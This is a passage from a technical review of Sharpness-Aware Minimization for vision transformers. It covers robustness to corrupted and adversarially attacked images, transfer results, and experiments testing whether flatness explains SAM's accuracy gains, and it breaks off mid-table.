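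## Robustness and transfer experiments

SAM improves ViTs more on altered images than on ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues found that it raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 5.3 points on clean ImageNet images and 9.9 points on corrupted ones. The higher clean accuracy probably does not explain the whole difference, although more accurate networks usually do better on corrupted images too. SAM alone gives ViTs little protection against deliberate attacks, but it works well with adversarial training.

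### Three tests of robustness

Papers use the word "robustness" for three different things:

- ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, bad weather and other corruptions to photographs. Chen and colleagues report the average accuracy over 19 corruptions at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, contains 30,000 artistic renditions of ImageNet images. It tests whether a network still recognizes an object when the style changes.
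- An adversarial attack searches for a tiny change to the pixels that makes one particular network fail. It usually follows the network's own gradient, so it tests something close to the worst case.

A change that improves accuracy on one robustness benchmark can lower it on another. When Chen and colleagues added adversarial training to a ViT-B/16 trained with SAM, accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-R but fell from 56.5% to 51.4% on ImageNet-C.

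### Corrupted images and artistic renditions

These are results for networks trained with basic preprocessing and no adversarial training:

| Network | ImageNet-C, without → with SAM | ImageNet-R, without → with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.6% → 46.5% | 22.2% → 23.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.0% → 52.2% | 25.3% → 25.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | 46.5% → 53.0% | 20.0% → 24.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.6% → 56.5% | 20.1% → 26.4% |
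| Mixer-B/16 | 33.8% → 48.8% | 14.5% → 24.7% |

Without SAM, ViT-B/16 is behind ResNet-152 on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. With SAM, it is 4.3 points ahead on ImageNet-C but only 0.7 ahead on ImageNet-R. ResNet-152 gains almost nothing from SAM on ImageNet-R.

### Is the gain larger than clean accuracy predicts?

Chen and colleagues point out that SAM improved ViT-B/16 by 21.2% in relative terms on ImageNet-C and by only 7.1% on clean images. This comparison does not settle whether SAM adds robustness beyond what higher clean accuracy would bring, because accuracy on corrupted images may normally rise faster than clean accuracy. It does among their six ResNets trained without SAM, where a linear fit gives about 1.9 points on ImageNet-C for every point of clean accuracy. At that rate, the ViT's clean gain of 5.3 points would bring about 10 points on ImageNet-C, which is all of its gain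 there.

The ViTs follow a much flatter line. Among the six trained without SAM, clean accuracy ranges from 68.4% to 76.0%, and each extra point adds only about 0.5 points on ImageNet-C. At the clean accuracy ViT-B/16 reaches with SAM, this line predicts about 49.4% on ImageNet-C, 7 points below the measured 56.5%. The ViT line is the more relevant one, but it is based on six networks, and this prediction extrapolates well beyond the most accurate of them.

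Some pairs of networks allow a comparison without a fitted line:

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 without SAM | 74.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B/32 with SAM | 73.6% | 50.7% |
| R50-B/16 hybrid without SAM | 79.7% | 54.4% |
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | 79.9% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-152x2 without SAM | 79.3% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-152 with SAM | 79.3% | 52.2% |

In the first pair, the SAM-trained network is less accurate on clean images but 4.1 points better on corrupted ones. Its larger patches probably don't explain this, since without SAM, ViT-B/32 scores 2.6 points lower than ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C. The advantage is about 2 points in the second pair, where the hybrid also contains convolutions, and 1.4 points for the ResNets.

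The ImageNet-R results are the clearest evidence that SAM's robustness gains do not come only from higher clean accuracy. The six ViTs trained without SAM all score between 19.0% and 20.1% on ImageNet-R, although their clean accuracies differ by up to 7.6 points. Higher clean accuracy alone should therefore bring almost no improvement, but SAM improved ViT-B/16's score by 6.3 points.

SAM probably does make ViTs more robust to these changes than expected from their clean accuracy, though the extra gain on ImageNet-C could be anywhere from about 2 to 7 points. Training the same architecture with and without SAM to the same clean accuracy, over several seeds, would settle the question. Chen and colleagues already had a nearly suitable network, a ViT-B/16 trained with SAM on half of ImageNet, which has nearly the same clean accuracy as the ordinary network trained on all of it, but they report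 no ImageNet-C result for it. The ViT trained with strong augmentation would be a worse control, because RandAugment distorts the training images in ways that may resemble the test corruptions.

The benefit also does not appear everywhere. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a small ResNet on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It scored 34.9% with SGD and 32.6% with SAM, although SAM gave higher accuracy on clean images. Two SAM variants did slightly better than SGD, at 36.3% and 36.7%. The test used 1,000 images and one severity level, so differences of about two points are weak evidence in either direction.

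### Perturbing weights and pixels together

Adversarial training replaces the training images with attacked versions of them. It has the same min-max form as SAM, except that it perturbs the pixels x where SAM perturbs the weights w. Chen and colleagues combined the two in a three-level objective:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 2/255 of L(w + ε, x + δ, y).

Here y is the correct label, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, each value may change by at most 2, a difference that is hard to see.

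Solving both inner problems properly would be expensive, so they used one gradient step for each. An update works like this:

1. Add a small random change to each image, within the limit.
2. Run one forward and backward pass, which gives the gradients with respect to both the weights and the pixels.
3. Move the weights a distance ρ along their gradient, and move each pixel value up or down according to the sign of its gradient, again within the limit.
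4. Compute a second gradient with the changed weights and images, and use it to update the original weights.

This form of adversarial training already needs two gradients per step, one for the attack and one for the update. SAM uses the same two, so it adds almost no computation here.

Chen and colleagues then attacked the trained networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step along the pixel gradient and keeps the result within the limit. The last column of the table is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

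| Network, adversarially trained | Clean, without → with SAM | Under attack, without → with SAM | Accuracy kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 75.5% → 75.1% | 59.2% → 61.0% | 78% → 81% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.8% → 76.7% | 54.3% → 62.0% | 75% → 81% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 62.8% → 73.9% | 42.5% → 59.8% | 68% → 81% |

SAM raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 7.7 points under attack and 3.9 points on clean images, so the improvement under attack doesn't come only from higher clean accuracy. With SAM, all three networks keep about 81% of their clean accuracy under attack, while without it the ViT and the MLP-Mixer keep a smaller share than the ResNet.

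The ResNets benefited little. All three sizes lost 0.4 to 0.7 points on clean images. ResNet-50 gained only 0.9 points under attack and lost 0.1 on ImageNet-C.

The attack was fairly weak. Each step changed a pixel value by 0.25 on the 0–255 scale, so ten steps could change it by at most 2.5, barely more than the limit of 2. A stronger attack would probably lower all the scores and might change the size of SAM's gain.

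### SAM without adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues asked whether SAM protects a network that never sees an attacked image. They used AutoAttack, which runs several different attacks, so that a network cannot pass by defeating only one of them. On CIFAR-100, a small ResNet had these accuracies:

| Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
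| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training | 64.2% | 57.5% |

The paper's opening example compares SAM with Adam, which makes the improvement look larger than a comparison with SGD would. Still, SAM more than doubled SGD's score with no loss of clean accuracy.

However, the attack was tiny. It limited the L2 norm of the pixel change to 32/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, this changes each one by about 0.6 on the 0–255 scale. The attack still fooled the SAM-trained network on three quarters of the images.

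The gain was small for DeiT, the data-efficient ViT of Touvron and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. SAM raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.3% to 24.2%, while adversarial training raised it to 51.9%. SAM helped more against StAdv, an attack that warps the image, raising accuracy from 11.2% to 19.6%. DeiT reached only 69% accuracy on clean images, compared with 94% to 95% for the ResNets, so we can infer little from these results about how a well-trained ViT would respond.

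Zhang and colleagues also studied a linear classifier with one robust feature and many weak features of strength η, where small perturbations can flip only the weak features. Adversarial training with perturbations of size up to ε multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by η/(η − ε). For small ε, SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the weight and SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. Adversarial training perturbs inputs and SAM perturbs weights, so equal values of ε are not equally strong. Still, as in the experiments, both methods help, and SAM helps much less.

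### When do flat weights give stable predictions?

For a linear function, changing the input and changing the weight can have the same effect. If the output is wx with w = 2 and x = 5, raising x by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the output, and so does raising w by 0.04. In a layer that computes Wx, the pixel change δ has the same effect as the weight change

Δ = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²,

which has length ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. If the loss on an image stays low for every weight change up to length ρ, it therefore also stays low for every pixel change with ‖Wδ‖ ≤ ρ‖x‖.

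The patch embedding of a ViT is a linear layer of this kind, but it applies the same weights to all 196 patches. A single weight change has to reproduce the effect of the pixel changes in every patch, and its norm may have to be very large if many patches look alike. SAM also computes one weight change to raise the average loss over a group of images, whereas an attacker picks a separate pixel change for each image. Low loss under SAM's perturbation is therefore a much weaker condition than the argument requires.

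Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extend the argument to nonlinear networks. Their theorem implies that if the loss on every image stays low for all weight changes up to length b, it stays low for pixel changes up to about

b · σ_θ / σ_x.

Here σ_x is the largest factor by which the network amplifies a small pixel change, and σ_θ is the smallest factor by which it amplifies a small weight change, over all directions in which the output can move. With b = 0.1, σ_θ = 5 and σ_x = 50, the protected radius is 0.01. A flatter network is not necessarily more robust, because flattening may also change the ratio σ_θ/σ_x.

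Their experiments test augmentation rather than SAM, and they show that a model can become much more robust to image corruption without becoming more robust to adversarial attack. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, gave a WideResNet a flatter minimum on CIFAR-10 and cut its error on corrupted images from 30.5% to 15.2%. Under an adversarial attack that limits the change to each pixel, the error was 98.5% without AugMix and 99.6% with it.

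*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) restates a lemma by Ravikumar and colleagues that bounds the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels by k times its length with respect to the weights. Since SAM roughly penalizes the weight gradient, it should also limit the pixel gradient. But k grows with the size of the first layer's weights, and SAM makes the weights of ViT-B/16 larger overall. The lemma also applies only to very small pixel changes.

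Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, give the most explicit bound. They split a network into a feature extractor φ and a final linear layer with weights w, and measure relative sharpness as κ = ‖w‖² Tr(H), where H is the Hessian for the final layer. For one image this equals

κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. At a minimum, a pixel change of length δ raises the loss by at most

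(δ²L² / 2r²) · κ + (δ³L⁶ / 24r³) · km,

with k classes and m features. L is the largest factor by which φ stretches a change in the image, and r is the smallest length of a feature vector. The images are scaled to length 1 or less.

Lowering κ shrinks only the first term. For the final layer of ViT-B/16, km = 1,000 × 768. If L = 10 and r = 1, then even at κ = 0 the bound guarantees a loss increase below 1 only for pixel changes shorter than about 0.0003. Walter and colleagues did not intend the bound to be tight, but it shows that flat weights are not enough for robustness if the features react strongly to the pixels. They also argue that the last layer determines the curvature of the earlier ones, and note that this argument fails for transformers because attention adds curvature of its own.

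Another problem with the formula for κ is that confident predictions lower the curvature, as in the two-class case described earlier, even when they are wrong. Walter and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked κ during the attack. It rose as the image approached the boundary between two classes, then fell almost to zero once the network had become confident in the wrong class. They also flattened the network by scaling up its final weights, which leaves its decisions unchanged. Small attacks then raised the loss less, but the same images still crossed into the wrong class.

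SAM is unlikely to produce flatness just by making networks more confident. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 had about twice the calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) of one trained with SAM. Networks with a large calibration error are usually overconfident.

### SAFER: applying SAM to a few sharp layers

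Adversarially trained networks often overfit, with accuracy on attacked test images falling while the training loss keeps improving. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that the loss on attacked images becomes sharper in weight space during this overfitting, and that stopping training early finds flatter solutions. This is a reason to combine adversarial training with SAM, but applying SAM to a whole ViT can make it harder for training to converge.

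In 2025, Gopal, Yang and colleagues, in *SAFER*, proposed applying it to only a few layers. After an initial period of ordinary adversarial training, the method repeats three steps:

1. Score each layer i by the length of the gradient of the attacked loss with respect to its weights, ‖∂L_adv/∂wᵢ‖, added up over a batch of images.
2. Select the top 5% or so of the layers, which means two layers in the small ViTs.
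3. Train these layers with SAM on attacked images for ten epochs and freeze all the others.

The score comes from SAM's linear approximation, so it measures slope, not curvature. Scoring can use as few as 50 images. An epoch took 298 seconds instead of 290, a small increase because generating the attacks takes most of the time.

The tests cover four families of ViTs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, about four times the limit that Chen and colleagues used. The table compares SAFER with adversarial training that applies SAM to the whole network.

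| Network and dataset | Clean, SAM → SAFER | 20-step PGD, SAM → SAFER | AutoAttack, SAM → SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, CIFAR-10 | 77.1% → 82.4% | 54.5% → 68.5% | 45.1% → 50.1% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 84.5% → 86.1% | 53.6% → 72.0% | 51.8% → 53.5% |
| Swin-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.0% → 86.5% | 51.6% → 52.0% | 47.3% → 50.1% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-100 | 56.5% → 60.2% | 29.3% → 32.6% | 25.5% → 25.5% |
| ViT-B, Imagenette | 94.6% → 97.7% | 69.5% → 72.4% | 68.1% → 70.3% |

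Across all pairs in the paper, the gain over full SAM ranges from 0.4 to 18.3 points under PGD, but only from 0 to 6.0 under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figures are the better measure of robustness. SAFER trains on PGD attacks, and an 18-point gain that shrinks to under 2 with a broader set of attacks mostly reflects resistance to PGD. Gopal and colleagues show that 100 PGD steps do no more damage than 20, so the attack did not stop too early, but it could still be following misleading gradients. The gains under three other types of attack in the *SAFER* supplement are also modest, ranging from 1.4 to 4.5 points.

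Choosing the sharp layers seems to matter. With randomly chosen layers, DeiT-Ti reached 65.5% under PGD but only 45.4% under AutoAttack, about the same as full SAM. So most of the PGD gain came from training a few layers at a time, while the AutoAttack gain depended on which layers were trained. Training the same sharp layers with SGD would be a useful control, since Gopal and colleagues do not separate the effect of SAM from that of freezing the rest of the network.

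### Transfer to other datasets

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned their ImageNet networks on four smaller datasets. They used SAM only for the ImageNet training.

| Dataset | ViT-B/16 without SAM | ViT-B/16 with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| Oxford Flowers | 88.5% | 91.8% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 91.9% | 93.1% |
| Average | 91.5% | 93.2% |

With SAM, average transfer accuracy also rose from 90.0% to 92.6% for ViT-S/16 and from 86.1% to 91.7% for Mixer-B/16. The benefit of SAM therefore persists after ordinary fine-tuning. For ViT-B/16, SAM removed about 20% of the transfer errors on average, nearly the same share as on ImageNet, so the transfer gain may simply come from starting with a more accurate network. The paper gives no transfer results for ResNets trained without SAM, so its results cannot show whether ViTs benefit more than ResNets.

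SAM can also help during fine-tuning, as it did in the LE-SAM experiments. Gopal and colleagues report much larger gains for adversarial fine-tuning. They trained ViT-L on CIFAR-10 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. Replacing SGD with SAM raised clean accuracy from 79.2% to 85.4% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 48.8% to 67.2%. SAFER added only about one more point to each. These LoRA runs have no AutoAttack results, so the 18-point gain under PGD may overstate the improvement in robustness, as the PGD gain did for SAFER on ViT-B.

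## Tests of whether flatness explains the gains

SAM is usually said to raise accuracy by lowering sharpness. The accuracy gain is well established for ViTs trained on ImageNet with basic preprocessing. SAM also lowered both sharpness measures that Chen and colleagues used, though it raises some other measures in other networks. The causal claim is harder to test, because SAM could lower sharpness and raise accuracy without either effect causing the other.

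The ImageNet results are evidence against a simple version of the claim that flatness explains the gains. SAM and strong augmentation brought ViT-B/16 to nearly the same accuracy, but SAM lowered λ_max and augmentation more than doubled it. A ViT can therefore get almost all of the gain even when the loss curves more sharply in its sharpest direction.

Average flatness fits this comparison better, since both methods made the network far less sensitive to random noise on its weights. But it does not track accuracy when weight decay changes. Without SAM, the rise due to noise grew from 3.71 to 6.23 between weight decays of 0.2 and 0.5, while accuracy stayed within half a percentage point.

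Because a few runs of one network cannot show whether flatness explains SAM's gains, researchers have compared sharpness with test error across many networks. They have also altered SAM to see whether accuracy can change independently of sharpness.

### Sharpness and test error across hundreds of networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether adaptive sharpness, which scales each perturbation to the size of the weight, predicts how well a network does on new data. They considered a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error correlate closely, and a weak one, that the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too. The weak hypothesis would be enough to justify searching for flat minima.

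They measured the correlation with Kendall's rank coefficient, which compares the networks in pairs:

τ = 2 / (M(M − 1)) · Σ over i < j of sign(tᵢ − tⱼ) · sign(sᵢ − sⱼ).

Here M is the number of networks, t is the test error and s is the sharpness. A pair counts as +1 if the sharper network has the higher error and −1 if it has the lower. Suppose three networks have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 20%, 25% and 22%. Two pairs count as +1 and one as −1, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. A value of 1 would mean that the networks have the same order by sharpness as by test error.

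The survey included 56 ViT-B/16 networks that other researchers had trained from scratch on ImageNet. The recipes differed in augmentation, weight decay, dropout, stochastic depth and which of two learning rates they used in a final stage of fine-tuning. Test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there were large differences to predict.

Adaptive sharpness failed to predict the gains. With normalized class scores, it separated the networks trained with dropout or stochastic depth from the others, but the two groups did not correspond to good and bad networks. Without normalization, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error, both on ImageNet and on altered test sets such as ImageNet-R. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k performed much better than those trained on ImageNet-1k alone, yet they were about as sharp or sharper.

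Another 72 networks consisted of the original CLIP ViT-B/32, a model trained to match images with captions, and 71 copies that another group had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not predict which copies had the lowest ImageNet error. Flatter networks consistently did worse on artistic renditions, sketches and a set of unusually difficult photographs.

The learning rate probably explains this reversal. A high learning rate during fine-tuning tends to give a flatter network, but it also moves the weights further from the original CLIP model, whose features work well on unfamiliar images. Lower sharpness then reflects a larger move away from CLIP, which in this case makes the network worse on those images.

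A smaller comparison used 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with the same recipe but different random seeds. Their error rates on one set of trick sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between error and sharpness never exceeded 0.04 on any of the tests. Because this is a language task, it provides little direct evidence about ViTs, but it makes it harder to attribute the survey's negative results entirely to mixed recipes.

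### Small networks trained to fit their data

Sharpness is harder to measure in the ImageNet networks because they had not fitted their training images perfectly. Away from a minimum, the loss has a slope, and for a small radius the slope affects worst-case sharpness more than the curvature does. To reduce this problem, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small ViTs on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, augmentation, mixup and SAM's radius (0, 0.05 or 0.1), and tried 12 definitions of sharpness.

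The correlation was strong among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, but it largely disappeared when all the ResNets were pooled, with τ at 0.30 or −0.36 depending on the version of adaptive sharpness. The ViTs showed no strong positive correlation even within groups that shared these settings. For one version, τ was −0.68, and ViTs whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error.

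The ViT result within groups is the survey's most direct evidence about SAM, because the recipes there differed only in learning rate and SAM radius. But changes in the learning rate could hide SAM's effect, so comparing matched pairs with and without SAM would be more informative.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a simple model to show why no single measure of sharpness should work everywhere. The model predicts with a weight vector β, and each entry of β is the product of two trained weights. When the model fits the data perfectly and the perturbations are suitably scaled, its average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of β's entries, and its worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest absolute value.

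The solutions β = (3, 0, 0) and β = (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) have sums of 3 and 4.5, so the first is flatter by the average-case measure. Their largest entries are 3 and 1.5, so the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The sparse solution is likely to generalize better if only a few inputs matter in the true rule, and the even one if all inputs matter equally, so the useful measure depends on the data. Across 200 such models trained on a sparse problem, even the right measure reached a correlation of only about 0.8 with test error.

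### What a correlation across recipes can say about SAM

A correlation across many training recipes shows whether sharpness predicts which of two networks is better when they may differ in augmentation, weight decay and much else. A SAM experiment compares two networks from the same recipe, so the correlation doesn't directly test whether flatness explains SAM's gains.

The correlation between sharpness and error can have opposite signs within a recipe and across recipes. Suppose one recipe gives networks with sharpness 1 and 2 and errors of 30% and 32%, and a better recipe gives sharpness 5 and 6 and errors of 22% and 24%. Within each recipe, the flatter network has lower error. Across all four networks, the two same-recipe pairs count as +1 and the four mixed pairs count as −1, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

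The survey's results therefore refute the general claim that flatter networks generalize better, at least for the measures tested, but they do not rule out that SAM improves a given ViT by flattening it. Even a strong positive correlation between sharpness and error would not have proved that SAM works this way, since the learning rate can affect both.

Sharpness predicts error among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, which is a fair comparison and the best reply for defenders of flatness. But ResNets gain less than a percentage point from SAM in most ImageNet experiments, while ViTs gain around five, and the small ViTs in the survey lack the correlation even among networks trained with the same augmentation. A defender would have to argue that adaptive sharpness misses the kind of flatness that matters in a ViT, and then name a measure that captures it.

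### Does SAM always flatten the network?

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* challenges the more basic claim that SAM lowers sharpness. The paper compares networks trained with and without SAM, using the same starting weights and order of training images, with ten seeds per setting. Two of its three sharpness measures, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, are designed to ignore the harmless rescalings described earlier. Larger values of both measures mean a sharper solution, despite the name "relative flatness".

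These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

SAM improved accuracy and made the network sharper by both measures, and the same happened on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while the Fisher–Rao norm fell from 0.48 to 0.43, so SAM does not always make the network sharper. The paper reports the same overall pattern for its ViTs. It also reports that increasing the SAM radius can raise both sharpness and accuracy, but that accuracy falls when the radius is too large.

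The authors think sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a small demonstration, they trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap shrank. A tight boundary seems to need more precisely set weights, whether or not the network has memorized anything.

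The ring experiment is convincing within its scope, since it shows sharp solutions that generalize perfectly. The CIFAR results might be explained more simply by confidence. The reported accuracies imply that the ordinary ResNet-18 classified essentially all its training images correctly. Such a network, like the rescaled classifiers discussed earlier, can look flatter just by becoming more confident.

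The calibration figures fit this explanation. SAM lowered the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 0.186 to 0.108, so it probably made the network less overconfident. None of the paper's three measures removes the effect of confidence. Repeating the comparison with the class scores divided by their spread would remove it and show how much of the sharpening is not due to confidence.

The claim that SAM flattens the network looks better supported for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Training loss rose while λ_max fell, so the flattening did not come from more confident predictions on the training images.

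### Perturbing only the normalization layers

Altering SAM tests more directly whether flatness causes the gain. If it does, a version of SAM that leaves the network sharp should lose the gain. In *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023) found a version that leaves a network sharper but more accurate.

A normalization layer such as LayerNorm standardizes its inputs, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each channel. These scales and shifts make up about 0.1% of a network's weights. SAM-ON applies SAM's perturbation only to them. The second gradient then updates the whole network as usual.

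The researchers tested ViTs on ImageNet and on both CIFAR datasets:

| Network and dataset | Base optimizer | No SAM | SAM | SAM-ON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/32, ImageNet | AdamW | 66.9% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| ViT-S/32, ImageNet | Lion | 68.2% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| ViT-T, CIFAR-100 | AdamW | 63.8% | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-100 | AdamW | 64.4% | 66.6% | 69.1% |

On ImageNet, SAM-ON kept all of SAM's gain. On CIFAR-100, its gain for the smaller ViT was several times that of ordinary SAM. It also preserved SAM's modest protection against very small adversarial attacks. Under an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, the ImageNet ViT trained with AdamW scored 15.0% without SAM, 29.7% with SAM and 32.5% with SAM-ON.

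Müller and colleagues made their main sharpness comparison on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100. They used worst-case adaptive sharpness with normalized class scores, so differences in confidence should matter much less than in the ResNet-18 results above. The last column gives the rise in loss when each weight may change by up to 0.5% of its value.

| Training | Test accuracy | Worst-case adaptive sharpness |
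|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80.7% | 0.201 |
| SAM | 83.1% | 0.139 |
| SAM-ON | 84.2% | 0.296 |

The SAM-ON network was about 47% sharper than the SGD network and 3.5 points more accurate. So a gain of this size in this network does not require lower sharpness over all the weights. SAM-ON was also sharper than SAM by most of the other measures tested.

Perturbing fewer weights does not explain the result by itself. Perturbing the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 81.0% accuracy on the WideResNet, hardly better than SGD. Perturbing everything except the normalization layers lowered accuracy sharply for some variants of SAM, but with a larger radius, others did about as well as ordinary SAM. Perturbing the normalization layers is thus very effective, but not always necessary.

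SAM-ON's perturbation is also larger than one would expect from the small share of weights it changes. The normalization layers of ViT-S contain about 19,200 scales and shifts. SAM-ON's best radius on ImageNet with AdamW was 15, which would move each of them by about 0.11 if spread evenly. Ordinary SAM's best radius was 1, which would move each of 23 million weights by about 0.0002. Changing one scale γ by 10% has the same effect as changing every weight applied to that channel in the next layer by 10%, so SAM-ON disturbs whole channels at once.

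Flatness might still explain the gains in a narrower sense. SAM-ON may produce a network whose loss stays low when whole channels change in strength, even though it rises steeply in other directions, and perhaps only this kind of flatness matters. Measuring sharpness with perturbations limited to the normalization layers would test this, preferably in the ImageNet ViTs, where SAM and SAM-ON have almost equal accuracy.

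### Using SAM only at the end of training

The best experimental support for the flatness explanation comes from switching to SAM late in training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD and changed to SAM for the last few epochs. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five of 200 epochs gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout, and λ_max fell to about the same level.

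Networks trained in the reverse order, with SAM for the first 80% of the run and then with SGD, ended up sharp and closed less than half of the error gap between full SGD and full SAM training. Accuracy and flatness therefore moved together whichever optimizer came first, as one would expect if flatness caused the gain.

Zhou and colleagues explain the speed of the change through stability. SGD can settle only at minima that are flat enough for its step size and the noise in its gradients. In their simplified setting, that condition is

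h ≤ B / (η²γ),

where h is the sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues, B the batch size, η the learning rate and γ (no relation to the scale in a normalization layer) a measure of how strongly the gradient noise lines up with the steep directions. SAM's condition is stricter:

h · (1 + ρ²γh / B) ≤ B / (η²γ).

Suppose the right-hand side is 100 and ρ²γ/B is 0.01. SGD can stay at a minimum with h = 100, but SAM can stay only at minima where h is at most about 62. If training switches to SAM at the minimum with h = 100, the weights move away exponentially fast and settle at a flatter point.

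The new point lies in the same valley. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the two-weight loss

L(u, v) = ½ tanh²(v · tanh(u)).

Every point with v = 0 has zero loss and curvature tanh²(u), which is about 0.93 at u = 2 and 0.21 at u = 0.5. SGD stops where it first reaches the valley floor, and SAM then moves along the floor towards smaller u. In experiments on real networks, the loss did not rise along the straight line between the SGD solution and the later SAM solution, which is consistent with SAM moving along a valley floor.

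The theory assumes squared error and a simplified SAM whose perturbation shrinks with the gradient. It explains why SAM finds flatter points, but not why those points should do better on new images. The experiments do not settle this either, since a few epochs of SAM may change the network's features as well as its curvature. Adversarial training in only the last few epochs also gave nearly the robustness of full adversarial training, so the final phase of training may strongly influence many properties of a network.

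Zhou and colleagues trained two small ViTs on CIFAR-100 with Adam before switching to SAM, but a software limitation kept them from computing curvature, so the evidence for ViTs covers only accuracy. They used a constant learning rate, which helps late changes take effect. The ImageNet recipe of Chen and colleagues lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve, so the rate would be below 0.1% of its peak for the last five of 300 epochs. Under that schedule, the switch to SAM would probably have to come earlier.

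The finding that SGD erases the benefit of early SAM also seems to conflict with the transfer experiments, where ViTs kept a gain after ordinary fine-tuning. The two results may be compatible, because fine-tuning is short and starts from a finished network, whereas Zhou and colleagues continued training with SGD for many epochs at a fairly high learning rate.

### Perturbations from small groups of images

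In the ImageNet runs of Chen and colleagues, each of 128 processor cores computed its own perturbation from 32 images. This reduces communication between the cores, but it also changes the penalty that SAM approximately adds to the loss, which is ρ times the gradient's length. The penalty now uses the average length of the cores' gradients instead of the length of their average gradient.

Shared and separate perturbations can give very different penalties. Suppose two images have gradients (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). Their average is (0, 0.1), so a shared perturbation would not change the first weight, and the penalty would be 0.1ρ. Separate perturbations would push the first weight in opposite directions for the two images, and the penalty would be about ρ, ten times as large. SAM with small groups therefore also penalizes differences between images' gradients. These differences are related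 to curvature, but they are not the same as the λ_max of the loss over the whole dataset, which the sharpness tables report.

Müller and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and confirmed Foret and colleagues' finding that smaller groups improve accuracy. The finding held at every batch size they tried, with both ordinary SAM and SAM-ON. They compared only accuracy, so their results do not show whether the sharpness of the full loss also fell. Small-group sharpness was also the better predictor in Foret and colleagues' test, which suggests that flatness of the full loss is at best part of the explanation.

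No controlled comparison of group sizes seems to exist for ViTs, but two separate experiments on ViT-S/32 suggest that very small groups are not essential. Chen and colleagues gained 2.1 points with groups of 32 images and a radius of 0.05. Müller and colleagues gained 4.6 points with groups of 128 and a radius of 1. The experiments also differed in batch size, learning rate and weight decay, so the larger gain cannot be attributed to the larger groups.

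The three alterations compare as follows:

| Change to SAM | Tests on ViTs | Where researchers measured sharpness | Did accuracy and flatness rise together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only normalization layers | ImageNet and CIFAR, accuracy and robustness | WideResNet on CIFAR-100 | No, accuracy rose and the network got sharper |
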